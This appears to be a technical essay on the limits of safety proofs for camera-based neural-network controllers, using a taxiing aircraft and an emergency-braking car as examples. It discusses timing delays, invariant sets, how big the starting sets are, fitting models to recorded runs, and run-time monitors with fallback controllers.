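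A similar difficulty appears in the theory of safety games, in which a controller tries to keep a system out of bad states whatever its surroundings do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, cites a proof that a game with delayed observations is equivalent to an ordinary game with exponentially many states. Suppose a car has 10,000 ordinary states and ten levels of braking. Four pending commands can occur in 10,000 combinations, so the equivalent game has 100 million states. Each further control period of delay multiplies that number by ten.

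Some verifiers can avoid the largest grids. If every run starts with the brakes off, the pending commands are known at the start, so a verifier that follows each starting cell forwards only has to divide distance and speed into cells. It must still preserve the link between each pending command and the state that produced it, or its reachable sets will quickly become too wide. Methods that round to whole cells every few steps lose this link unless the grid includes the pending commands.

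### Letting the delay vary within an interval

Engineers can also let the delay take any value up to a limit. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is turning with a steering angle of −4° and the controller now orders −2°. If the new command takes effect at once, the heading changes by about 2° over the next second. If it takes effect after 0.2 seconds, the heading changes by

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4°

and every delay in between gives a value between 2° and 2.4°. The verifier can add this range to the set of possible next states. The range is 0.4° wide, or slightly less than one cell, and it covers jitter as well, because the delay can take a different value at every step. The verifier still has to know the previous command, which means adding one variable.

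A cruder method, which needs no new variables, lets the controller act on any image that the camera could have recorded during the last 0.2 seconds. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the obstacle could have been up to about 4 metres farther away when the image was recorded, and the car up to 1.6 metres per second faster. For each cell, the verifier would therefore have to include the commands for states almost seven cells away in distance and more than five in speed. The method is conservative because the modelled controller can use a fresh image at one step and an old one at the next. It also covers dropped frames, as long as no image in use is more than 0.2 seconds old. However, the wider range of commands would leave many safe cells near the boundary unproven.

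Both methods need a limit on delay that the real vehicle never exceeds. A median, such as the 1.50 seconds measured for DriveVA, is not enough, because half of the delays were longer.

### Recent methods for delay and jitter

Control theorists have developed methods that avoid grids altogether. *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter* (2026) deals with controllers that share a computer with other tasks and sometimes have to wait for it. It writes the time between two decisions as

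t(k+1) − t(k) = h·(1 + ε(k)), with |ε(k)| ≤ ε̄

where ε̄ is the jitter bound. A bound of 0.1 on a period of one second, for example, allows intervals from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. The method designs a controller that keeps the system stable for every sequence of intervals within the bound, and engineers can trade a larger bound against better performance under normal conditions. It applies to linear systems and linear controllers, so it does not cover a neural network.

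*Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to neural controllers that make decisions at irregular intervals. It proves stability, which roughly means that the system settles and stays settled. Stability alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway. With a one-second delay, the taxiing loop is stable, but an aircraft that starts 9 metres from the line and points 10° outwards still crosses the edge before it turns back.

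*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) addresses safety itself, for neural controllers with a time delay and uncertain equations of motion. As its title indicates, it seeks guarantees that hold for any length of delay. Where such a guarantee exists, nobody has to measure the delay. None can exist for the taxiing aircraft, whose loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds 2.2 seconds. A proof for that system must specify a maximum delay. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave even the simpler case of a varying control rate to future work.

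## Small initial sets, short horizons and inconclusive cells

A proof's guarantee applies only if the vehicle's real state lies in the initial set when the controller takes over. This is the start premise, and it must hold however accurately the model describes the camera, the motion and the timing. In the published proofs, the initial set ranges from almost a whole runway to a band of speeds 0.4 metres per second wide, and the horizon ranges from 0.4 seconds to all future time.

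### How a finite computation can cover all future time

A verifier can compute only finitely many steps. If a proof covers 20 steps, the vehicle may still crash at the 21st.

A proof over a short horizon can establish very little, as in the CartPole problem that Geng and colleagues use. The pole starts at an angle of 3.4° to 6.9° and must not lean more than 12° during 20 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 0.4 seconds in all. With the problem's standard constants, a pole that starts at rest at 3.4° leans between 8° and 9° after 0.4 seconds if nothing pushes the cart, so it meets the requirement without a controller. It passes 12° about a tenth of a second later. From the hardest starts, an uncontrolled pole would lean more than 20° by the end of the horizon, so the controller has to act, but the proof still does not show that the pole stays up after 0.4 seconds.

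A short horizon is enough for some requirements. In MountainCar, the car has to reach the top of the hill at some point within the horizon, and nothing that happens later can undo that. Staying on a runway is different because the task has no natural end. A proof for all future time then needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves. If F(I) is the set of all states that the modelled system can reach from a set I in one control period, I is invariant when

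F(I) ⊆ I

As Song, Wang and Yang (2026) explain in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, a system that starts in an invariant set I is safe for all time if I contains no unsafe state. The system is still in I after one period, so the same argument applies to every later period. The verifier therefore only has to check one step, plus the motion between two decisions.

Finding an invariant set is harder than checking one. For the taxiing aircraft, no box of offsets and headings is invariant if it includes headings to both sides, because in one corner the aircraft is at the largest offset and pointing further out. For example, if the box contains all states within 1 metre of the centre line and 5° of straight ahead, an aircraft that is 1 metre to the right and points 5° to the right will, a second later, be about 1.3 metres to the right and outside the box. An invariant set has to be slanted, so that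 it allows the largest offsets only when the aircraft points back towards the line.

The 16-second taxiing result in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* approximates a slanted set with a staircase of grid cells. Song and colleagues instead train an invertible neural network to warp the state space so that a slanted set becomes a box, then use a verifier to check one step. They found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, but the controllers in those systems receive the state directly instead of camera images.

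The other taxiing result, that the aircraft stays on the runway, also holds for all time in the model. The verifier marks a cell safe only if all its successors are safe, so the safe cells form an invariant set.

The two taxiing results have different starting states. The 16-second result starts from the full width of the runway with headings within 10°. Some of these aircraft start at the very edge pointing outwards and leave the runway before they return to the line, so the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway from every start in this set is false. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft pointing 10° outwards drifts about another 40 centimetres before it turns back, so it leaves the runway if it starts closer to the edge than that. When Cai and colleagues tested variants of the problem for staying on the runway, they used smaller initial sets. One reached only 9 metres from the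 line. Another reached 9.9 metres, but only on one side and with the aircraft pointing straight ahead or up to 10° towards the line.

### Published starting states and horizons

| Proof | Starting states | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing (Katz and colleagues) | Up to 10 m from the line, heading within 10° | Unlimited, after 16 s of computed motion |
| Braking (Akinwande and colleagues) | Up to 60 m from the obstacle, up to 30 m/s, one cell at a time | 11.9 s |
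| Braking (Geng and colleagues) | 6 to 8 m from the obstacle, 6 to 6.4 m/s | 2 s |
| CartPole (Geng and colleagues) | Pole leaning 3.4° to 6.9°, cart and pole moving slowly | 0.4 s |

Akinwande and colleagues use a horizon of 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for the car to stop in every braking run in their model. The modelled car decelerates by at least 2.53 m/s² even with its brakes off, so it stops from 30 m/s just within the horizon. This result depends on the model's generous deceleration. Geng and colleagues assume that a car with its brakes off decelerates by at most 0.55 m/s², and under that assumption a car that brakes only lightly could still be moving after 11.9 seconds.

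Geng and colleagues chose 2 seconds for their own braking problem so that the horizon covers a full stop, which it does if the car's braking averages at least 3.2 metres per second squared. But their formal requirement is only that the car never touches the obstacle during the 2 seconds and is at most 3.5 metres from it at the end. It sets no limit on the final speed. In their equations, a car that starts 8 metres away at 6.4 metres per second and brakes at a steady 2.6 metres per second squared is 14 centimetres from the obstacle after 2 seconds, still moving at 1.2 metres per second. It meets the requirement and hits the obstacle 0.2 seconds later. The trained controller might never brake this gently, but a certificate for the requirement as written does not rule it out. Also requiring the final speed to be zero would exclude such cases.

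This initial set covers the area of fewer than five of the 10,000 distance and speed cells in the larger braking problem. But it also includes a range of brake strengths, which the larger problem leaves out, so its small size alone does not make the result weaker.

### What the open cells turned out to contain

The table shows the verdicts on the 10,000 cells of the larger braking problem at 20 decisions per second. A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor.

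| Result | Cai and colleagues, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues, colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Found unsafe | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Open | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

An open cell is one that the verifier marked inconclusive. It may be entirely safe, entirely unsafe or a mixture.

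Both teams analysed the same surrogate and controller for the grey images, so the later counts show how many of the earlier open cells were safe. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues left open, 3,867 were safe and one was unsafe. Counting all the open cells as unsafe would have badly underrated the controller, but approving them all would have included one from which the modelled car can crash.

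Open cells will not always turn out so well. Cai and colleagues had already found nearly all the unsafe cells by running 5,000 simulations in each, and the cells left open had all passed without a crash. The number of open cells also depends on how often the controller acts, as the results at lower control rates showed.

Akinwande and colleagues proved 2,208 of the previously open cells safe by following the car forwards and 1,105 by working backwards as well. In the backward analysis, the verifier follows the car forwards for some steps, then computes which states could still lead to a collision in the time that remains. If the two sets do not overlap, the cell is safe. This analysis also proved all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had verified, so it accounts for 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, explains that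 a forward calculation suits a given initial set, while a backward one shows in general which states are safe to start from. A map of safe cells therefore lets an engineer choose the initial set after the analysis instead of guessing it beforehand. For the same controller, the 2026 results provide more than twice as many safe cells as the 2025 results.

In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues resolved over 80% of the cells, but that figure includes unsafe cells. They proved only 47% of the cells safe. Their verifier had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and they estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Geng and colleagues also count a cell as settled when they prove that every start in it violates the requirement.

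### Crashes that no controller could prevent

The 3,464 unsafe cells might suggest that the braking controller fails about a third of the time. Most of them are starts from which no controller could succeed. At full braking, the modelled car needs about

v² / (2 × 7.93)

metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. With the small addition that comes from the model's time steps, about 3,100 cells lie entirely closer to the obstacle than this distance, and about 200 more lie partly closer. Among the unsafe cells, there are therefore at least 150 in which full braking would have saved every start, and at most about 350 in which it would have saved any. Only these cells count against the controller. Even there, some starts may be safe, because Akinwande and colleagues mark a whole cell unsafe if a single sampled start leads to a crash.

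A controlled invariant set is a set of states from which some permitted sequence of commands can respect all the limits for all future time. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) develops a method to approximate the largest such set from inside and outside. That set would be a better baseline for judging a controller than the whole grid. In the braking example, about 6,900 cells contain at least one starting state from which full braking could maintain safety. The 6,536 cells with a safety proof are 95% of these, but only 65% of the grid.

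Neither figure is the probability that a car is safe. If Cai and colleagues had extended the grid from 60 metres to 120, it would have had 20,000 cells. Assuming that the controller stops the car from all the added starts, the safe share would have risen from 65% to 83% without any change to the car. Cars also do not start equally often in every cell. A car that approaches a visible obstacle from far away enters the grid at its outer edge, 60 metres away. The cells a few metres from the obstacle at motorway speed matter only if the obstacle appears very late, for example from behind a bend. To estimate a probability, an engineer would need to know how often each situation occurs in traffic.

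### Getting into the initial set

The proofs begin with the vehicle already in the initial set, so some other component, or a person, has to bring it there. This would be hard for the small braking set of Geng and colleagues, because a car approaching the obstacle at 6.2 metres per second spends only a third of a second between 8 and 6 metres away. A cruise control system would have to keep the car's speed within a band of about 1.4 kilometres per hour and hand over control in that third of a second. If its distance measurement could be off by half a metre, it could hand over only when the measurement was between 6.5 and 7.5 metres.

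A proof that a car maker could use would also have to account for brake strength, which the car may not know and which can affect whether a given distance and speed are safe. An engineer could restrict handovers to combinations of distance and speed that the verifier had proved safe for every brake strength in the range. Such a small initial set is reasonable in a problem meant for comparing verification methods, but a car maker would need to prove much more.

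Control of the taxiing aircraft is much easier to hand over because the safe cells cover most of the runway. A pilot who steers around an obstacle might still return control 9.8 metres from the line with the nose pointing 15° outwards. The system could check the aircraft's position and heading against the map of cells and take over only once the aircraft is in a safe one.

A gust of wind can hit the taxiing aircraft while the controller is steering. If the gust leaves the aircraft in a safe cell, the guarantee applies again from there once the premises hold. The braking car's initial set is too small to allow this. Soon after the car begins to brake, its speed drops below 6 metres per second and it leaves the set. If a disturbance outside the model then pushes it off its expected course, the proof cannot restart from its new state.

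### Joining proofs end to end

Defenders of small initial sets can reply that nobody needs one proof for the whole journey. One proof could cover the approach, another the braking, and so on. This works if every state in which one proof can end is an allowed start for the next. If R(T) is the reachable set at the end of the earlier proof and I′ is the initial set of the next one, the condition is

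R(T) ⊆ I′

Robot planners have used this idea for years. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) calls the set of states around a planned path a funnel, and requires the outlet of one funnel to lie inside the inlet of the next. The two then form a longer funnel, to which the planner can add more. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) gives all funnels the same inlet shape and the same outlet shape, and makes the outlet fit inside the inlet. Any two funnels then fit together wherever their planned paths meet, so there is no need to check every pair.

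A proof can also be chained with itself to cover a longer run. *DRYVR* (2017), a study of automotive systems, proves that if a manoeuvre ends inside its own initial set, the states computed for one pass cover any number of repeats. The CartPole proof cannot be repeated this way because its initial set contains only poles that lean by at least 3.4°, and a good controller brings the pole upright, outside that set.

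The condition applies to the computed end set, which is usually larger than the true one. Suppose a cruise control proof shows that the car ends at a speed between 5.8 and 6.6 metres per second, but the braking proof covers only starting speeds from 6 to 6.4. The two proofs cannot be combined, even if the real car always arrives at 6.2. The engineer has to compute the end set more tightly or extend the braking proof to more speeds.

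Even when the sets match, a chain of proofs can fail to guarantee safety if the proofs concern different harms. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives a simple counterexample with a point that moves along a line at a speed of up to 1. One controller has a proof that the point never goes below 0, and another has a proof that it never goes above 1. The point starts at 0.5, and the first controller moves it up for 2 seconds, to 2.5. This satisfies the first proof, but the point passes 1 before the second controller can take over. Similarly, a car whose lane-keeping proof ignores obstacles could end up too close to one for any braking proof to apply. Each proof in the chain therefore has to cover every relevant harm during the period it covers.

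Chaining solves the entry problem best when a journey follows a known sequence and starts from an easily checked state, such as a car parked with its engine off. It works less well when journeys can be interrupted, because a gust or a driver's intervention can at any point take the vehicle outside the states the chain covers. Covering the vehicle's new state would then require a proof with a large initial set. None of the taxiing and braking proofs comes with a matching proof about whatever controls the vehicle beforehand.

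### How often guarantees depend on the start

Guarantees that depend on starting states are also common outside image-based control. In their survey of assumptions, Li and colleagues classed 6% of their assumption tags as declared starting or operating states. They expected such assumptions mainly behind claims that a workable plan exists, but also found a notable share behind claims of safety and robustness. They concluded that many of these guarantees hold only for particular starting states. Such guarantees are valid but hard to compare, because two methods described as robust may cover regions that do not overlap.

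Li and colleagues would prefer guarantees that hold wherever in the operating range the system starts. Emergency braking cannot meet that standard over the grid used here, because in nearly a third of the cells the car is already too close to stop. Their practical advice, which suits braking better, is to state whether each guarantee depends on where the system starts, report the shape and size of the initial set, and show how the result changes as the set grows. The cell maps for taxiing and braking already provide much of this, since they show where safety ends. The CartPole result would need a further test with poles that start upright or lean the other way.

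## Ways to check the assumptions against the real system

Reporting how a guarantee depends on its assumptions is useful only if somebody can check whether they hold. Engineers can do some of this checking before the vehicle goes into service and some while it runs. No method removes every assumption, but each can replace a vague one, such as "the model is accurate", with one that measurements can support or refute.

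### Leaving a margin for the model's errors

An engineer can accept that the model is slightly wrong and check that the proof has room to spare. Suppose that, from any given state, the real vehicle and the modelled one reach next states at most ε apart. They then begin the second step from slightly different states, and the loop can shrink or stretch this difference. If it multiplies differences by at most L per step, the deviation d satisfies

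d(k+1) ≤ L·d(k) + ε

With no deviation at the start, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after T steps

d(T) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

The taxiing model updates the motion every 0.05 seconds, so the 16 seconds that Katz and colleagues computed contain 320 updates. Over that many updates, a small change in L makes a very large difference.

| L | Largest deviation after 320 steps | If ε is 1 millimetre |
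|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | just under 20ε | 2 centimetres |
| 1 | 320ε | 32 centimetres |
| 1.05 | about 1.2 × 10⁸ε | 120 kilometres |

An aircraft cannot taxi 120 kilometres in 16 seconds, so a bound that large rules nothing out. If the computed reachable set stays 9 metres clear of the unsafe region, the proof still holds for errors of up to 45 centimetres per step when L is 0.95, but only up to 75 billionths of a metre when L is 1.05. A shorter run tolerates larger errors, since the bound after 20 steps at L = 1.05 is only 33ε.

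L also depends on how the engineer measures the difference between two states. Suppose two taxiing aircraft have perfect estimates and point straight ahead, one on the centre line and the other a metre to the side. A second later, their offsets differ by 0.97 metres and their headings by 0.74°. If the engineer simply adds metres and degrees, the difference has grown from 1 to 1.71, even though the second aircraft is returning to the line. With a better weighting of offset against heading, L is about 0.77 per second, and errors add up to less than 4.4ε in that measure.

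A neural network can invalidate this calculation. If its estimate of the offset jumps by a metre when a painted dash enters the picture, two aircraft a centimetre apart will steer 0.74° differently, and no L near 1 describes such a jump. For the braking car, L is about 1 for errors in distance, because nothing corrects them during full braking. But a stop from 20 metres per second takes only 50 steps, and an error of 1 centimetre per step adds up to half a metre.

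A safety margin can make up for a model's approximation errors if they are small and either the control loop shrinks them or the run is short. The engineer still has to trust that the error bound ε covers the worst error at every state the real vehicle visits, including errors caused by images and delays.

### Fitting the model to recorded runs

Engineers can get error bounds from recordings by conformance testing. They start with a nominal model, which makes one prediction for each situation, and add a set of possible disturbances and measurement errors. They then look for the smallest such sets with which the model reproduces every recording:

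minimise the size of the reachable sets, subject to y_m(k) ∈ R_m(k) for every run m and step k

Here y_m(k) is what the sensors measured at step k of run m, and R_m(k) is the model's reachable set for the same starting state and commands. For example, suppose the nominal model predicts that an aircraft moves 15 centimetres sideways in the next second, and in 500 recordings it moved between 13 and 18. The smallest disturbance interval that explains all the recordings is −2 to +3 centimetres.

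Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, applied this to a real robot arm with six joints. They recorded 33 minutes of motion and treated each 4-millisecond sample as the start of a new test, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. They fitted six models of increasing detail. The simplest contained only the joint's motion, while the most detailed also included the program that estimates the joint's speed and a one-sample delay in each direction between computer and arm. For the first joint, the most detailed model's reachable sets were about a fifteenth of the size of the simplest model's, because the disturbance in the simplest model had to cover the effects of the missing parts.

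All six models reproduced all the recordings, so all six passed this test. Liu and colleagues then used each one to design a controller with the smallest possible tracking error. The controllers designed from models without the delay corrected errors far too strongly and made the real arm unstable. For the first joint, the position correction designed from the simplest model was about 27 times as strong as the one from the most detailed model. With the most detailed model, the arm's new recordings fitted on the first attempt.

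The original recordings came from a gentler controller, under which a delay of a few milliseconds hardly mattered, so a disturbance set fitted to them could not capture the delay's effect under a more aggressive controller. Liu and colleagues therefore repeatedly fit the model, design the controller and record new runs until the model covers the behaviour in the new runs. They point out that engineers cannot simply provoke unstable behaviour to record it, because this could endanger the robot and people nearby. Recordings of an aircraft leaving the runway are hard to obtain for the same reason.

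Liu and colleagues offer no figure for how likely an unrecorded run is to fit. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* supplies one. If the engineer adjusts d scale factors to fit n randomly chosen runs, the fitted model will reproduce a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

The researchers tested this on recordings from a KUKA industrial robot, with seven scale factors and 200 tests of half a second each. The formula guarantees 96.5%, and their trace-conformant model reproduced 98% of the unseen tests. Each additional way to explain an error adds to d, so more data is needed. They also smoothed the recordings before fitting, so the guarantee does not cover jolts that the smoothing removed.

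The researchers state that the guarantee does not hold when operating conditions change, so the new runs must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. An engineer could fit a perception contract this way, by enlarging the permitted estimation errors until they covered every recorded estimate, but recordings from cloudy mornings would not reveal the afternoon shadow that misled TaxiNet. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues widen their straight-line steering formulas until they cover the network's output, and call the result conformant, but their comparison uses a generator and a network in place of the real system, with no data from an aircraft.

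### A nested guarantee for new surroundings

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) verifies a system with data from one environment, then calculates how confident an engineer can be that the verified model still applies in another. It assumes that the control law and the equations of motion are known, so all the uncertainty lies in the camera and the perception network.

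Peper and colleagues' model resembles the confusion matrix that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for TaxiNet, but it contains a range for each error rate instead of a single number. TaxiNet's 30.4% rate of wrong "left" readings, for example, comes from 7,035 images, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 29.3% to 31.5%. With only 200 images and a similar share of errors, it would run from about 24% to 37%. Peper and colleagues divide the state space into tiles, compute such ranges for every tile, and combine the ranges with the equations of motion. The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which the probability of each step is known only to lie within a range.

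A program called a model checker then picks the most harmful probabilities within all these ranges, and the most harmful successor wherever a tile could lead to several others. This gives a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run succeeds.

For the new environment, the researchers record fresh runs and count the network's readings in each tile. They begin with the belief that every set of error rates is equally plausible, and update it with the counts by Bayes' rule. They then draw many possible sets of error rates from the updated belief and count how many fall inside the original ranges. If 78% do, the confidence 1 − γ for that tile is 78%. With a suitable confidence for the whole model, the guarantee reads

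Pr[ Pr(a run succeeds) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The inner probability concerns chance events during a run, and the outer one concerns whether the model is right. For example, if 1 − β = 58% and 1 − γ = 78%, the engineer is 78% confident that at least 58% of runs will succeed. The chance that the next run succeeds is then at least 0.78 × 0.58, or 45%.

In the first experiment, which used no camera, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting two walls, using noisy estimates of the target's position. Peper and colleagues verified a success rate of at least 58%, then simulated 1,000 runs in each of 14 test environments. Four matched the original, and in the other ten they shifted the position estimates to one side.

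| Shift in the estimates | Runs that succeeded | Confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None (four environments) | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy. The researchers left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they could not be certain whether the verified bound still held there. The experiment therefore shows that the method detects a change after which about half or more of the runs fail, but it did not test moderate changes, which an engineer is more likely to overlook.

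The bound also depends strongly on tile size. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the lower bound on the success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, while confidence in the model fell from 46% to 41%.

The second experiment used camera images of MountainCar with random noise added. Peper and colleagues divided the state space into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 images for each. They report a success rate of at least 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car is already moving fast towards the nearby hilltop. Under the standard MountainCar equations, it reaches the top in three or four steps even if the controller pushes it the wrong way throughout. The result therefore hardly tests the perception network, though it does confirm that the calculation works on a system with a camera.

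The guarantee requires the ranges to hold in all tiles at once. The researchers summarise a whole model by the median confidence over its tiles, because a few tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. Up to half the tiles can then have a lower confidence than the one reported. Their theorem is meant for the lowest confidence in any tile, which is more cautious, but even that can overstate the confidence that every range holds. If ten tiles each have a confidence of 90% and the beliefs about them are independent, the confidence that all ten are right is only 35%.

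The original ranges have a similar problem. The printed procedure divides the permitted 5% error among the possible readings within a tile, but not among the tiles. In the first experiment, which has 576 tiles, an average of up to 29 tiles could contain a range that misses the true rate. The procedure also computes ranges only for readings that occurred at least once, so it can leave out a rare error that is missing from the data. Wider ranges would fix both problems, but would also lower the bound on success.

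Like the TaxiNet model, this one draws a new error at every step, so it can badly underestimate the risk from errors with a common cause, even if every error rate lies within its range.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

The checks above all take place before the vehicle drives, whereas a run-time monitor checks an assumption during the drive. If the check fails, a fallback controller takes over. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to such designs, the monitor and fallback do not depend on the design of the main controller, which can therefore be new and complicated. Some designs switch fully to the fallback, while others change the main controller's command just enough to keep the vehicle safe.

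The transfer premises differ in how easily a monitor can check them:

| Premise | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Compare a satellite position with the map of safe cells before handover | An error in the satellite position |
| Image | Compare the network's estimate with one from another sensor | An error that affects both |
| Motion | Compare each new measured state with the model's prediction | Differences smaller than the measurement error |
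| Timing | Compare the time stamps of images and commands | Delays inside the camera or the brakes |
| Harm | None | A danger that nobody included in the unsafe set |

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) demonstrates this approach on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Cofer (2020) explains the design in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without using the network. One adds up satellite measurements of velocity, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one uses acceleration sensors. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a manager predicts where the aircraft is heading and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the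 aircraft stops on the runway less often.

The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

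This design is attractive because the safety argument no longer depends on the neural network. It needs a bound on the monitor's error and a proof about a braking aircraft. Suppose the aircraft travels at 5 metres per second, points 10° outwards and brakes at 2 metres per second squared with its wheels straight. It drifts 1.1 metres sideways before it stops. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it drifts another 0.4 metres, and the monitor's position can be wrong by a metre. To keep the offset within 10 metres, the monitor must therefore trigger a halt when it measures about 7.5 metres. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a slow aircraft that can simply stop, but a car in fast traffic or an aircraft about to land has no such simple fallback.

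### Missed, late and false alarms

A missed alarm invalidates the safety argument without anyone noticing. The vehicle leaves the reachable set, and the controller keeps running even though the proof no longer applies. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback to work has the same effect. If 1% of runs include a dangerous perception error and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, one run in 2,000 has no protection. The guarantee is then probabilistic and depends on the monitor's miss rate, which someone has to measure.

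*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses conformal prediction to limit how often a runtime monitor misses a failure, and plans an escape route in advance at every step. In one simulation, a drone's vision fails during a landing, and the drone aborts and flies away into open space. The researchers also tested the monitor on aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. To limit the miss rate to δ, the monitor needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, or it will raise the alarm all the time. That means at least 100 recorded failures for a miss rate of 1%, and at least 1,000 for 0.1%. The limit applies to failures like the recorded ones, so a monitor calibrated on fog has no guaranteed miss rate for glare.

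Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones. At 20 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image would stop a car 72 times per hour.

The best available measurement for taxiing comes from *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), which added a failure detector and a fallback that slows the aircraft whenever the detector raises an alarm. With both in place, the share of states from which the aircraft fails fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the failing states remained, and some may be so close to the runway edge that no fallback could help. The detector and fallback also slowed the system from 33 cycles per second to 25, so a proof for the original timing would no longer apply.

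Some monitors repeat part of the proof during the drive. The one in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) computes at each step which states the system could soon reach, and triggers the fallback before the system leaves the region where the proof holds. This warns earlier than checking only the current state, but it relies on the same equations of motion as the proof and on a correct measurement of where the vehicle is.

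*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the weakest condition on the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, then checks the outputs against that condition during operation. The method needs no second sensor. According to the paper, proving that a camera and a deep network always meet the condition is infeasible, so the method monitors the outputs instead.

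Neural networks can also output estimates of their own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a landing network whose uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, meaning that they match its errors on test data. These estimates can help detect faults, but they come from the same camera as the position estimate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure of sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the monitor's decision to let the system continue and the fallback. The taxiing demonstration reduces this risk by also using satellite and acceleration sensors.

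### When several premises fail together

When a vehicle has a separate monitor for each assumption, their outputs still have to be combined to judge whether the vehicle is safe. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) expresses the condition for safety as a logical formula over the assumptions. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption holds, and a composition function combines the estimates into one confidence in the guarantee. In two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

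Suppose safety requires all five transfer premises, and each holds with a probability of 95%. The probability that all five hold depends on how their failures are related. It is 77% if they fail independently, 75% if no two ever fail together, and 95% if they always fail together. Someone who monitors each premise separately cannot distinguish these cases without also studying how the failures coincide.

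Checking the assumptions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose a car travels at 18 metres per second and its controller brakes fully once it estimates that an obstacle is 24 metres away. Under the grey braking model, the car needs 20.4 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 3.6 metres. An engineer tests three deviations: a delay of 0.2 seconds, a low sun that makes the network overestimate distances by 10%, and a speed of 19 metres per second. The model has the car slowing at 2.53 metres per second squared even before its brakes respond, so at the original speed the delay adds only 2.4 metres to the stopping distance. If the car kept its full speed during the delay, it would need 3.6 metres more and have no margin left.

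| Deviation | Real distance when the controller orders braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 m | 20.4 m |
| Delay | 24.0 m | 22.8 m |
| Low sun | 21.8 m | 20.4 m |
| Higher speed | 24.0 m | 22.8 m |
| Delay and low sun | 21.8 m | 22.8 m |
| All three | 21.8 m | 25.3 m |

Each deviation alone leaves more than a metre to spare, so the car passes all three tests. Any two together cause a collision, and with all three the car hits the obstacle at about 27 kilometres per hour.

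Such combinations are more common than they would be if the premises failed independently, because one cause can violate several premises. Rain makes the road slippery, which affects Motion, and streaks the lens, which affects Image. Dark clouds can make the camera expose each picture for longer, which adds blur and delay.

As Li and colleagues use the term, an assumption concerns one particular combination of system, surroundings, model and data, so results from different combinations do not show that a proof's assumptions all hold at the same time. An engineer might measure the delay on a cool computer in a laboratory, the perception errors at walking pace and the braking on a dry track. Even if all three results are correct, together they may not describe any drive on a hot, wet evening.

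With ten levels for each of the three deviations, testing every combination takes 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for varying one deviation at a time. A proof can cover all combinations at once if its model includes the full ranges of delay, distance error and speed. Such a proof would fail for the car above, but it could succeed if the controller braked fully from an estimated distance of 28 metres, provided that the three ranges also hold when the deviations occur together.
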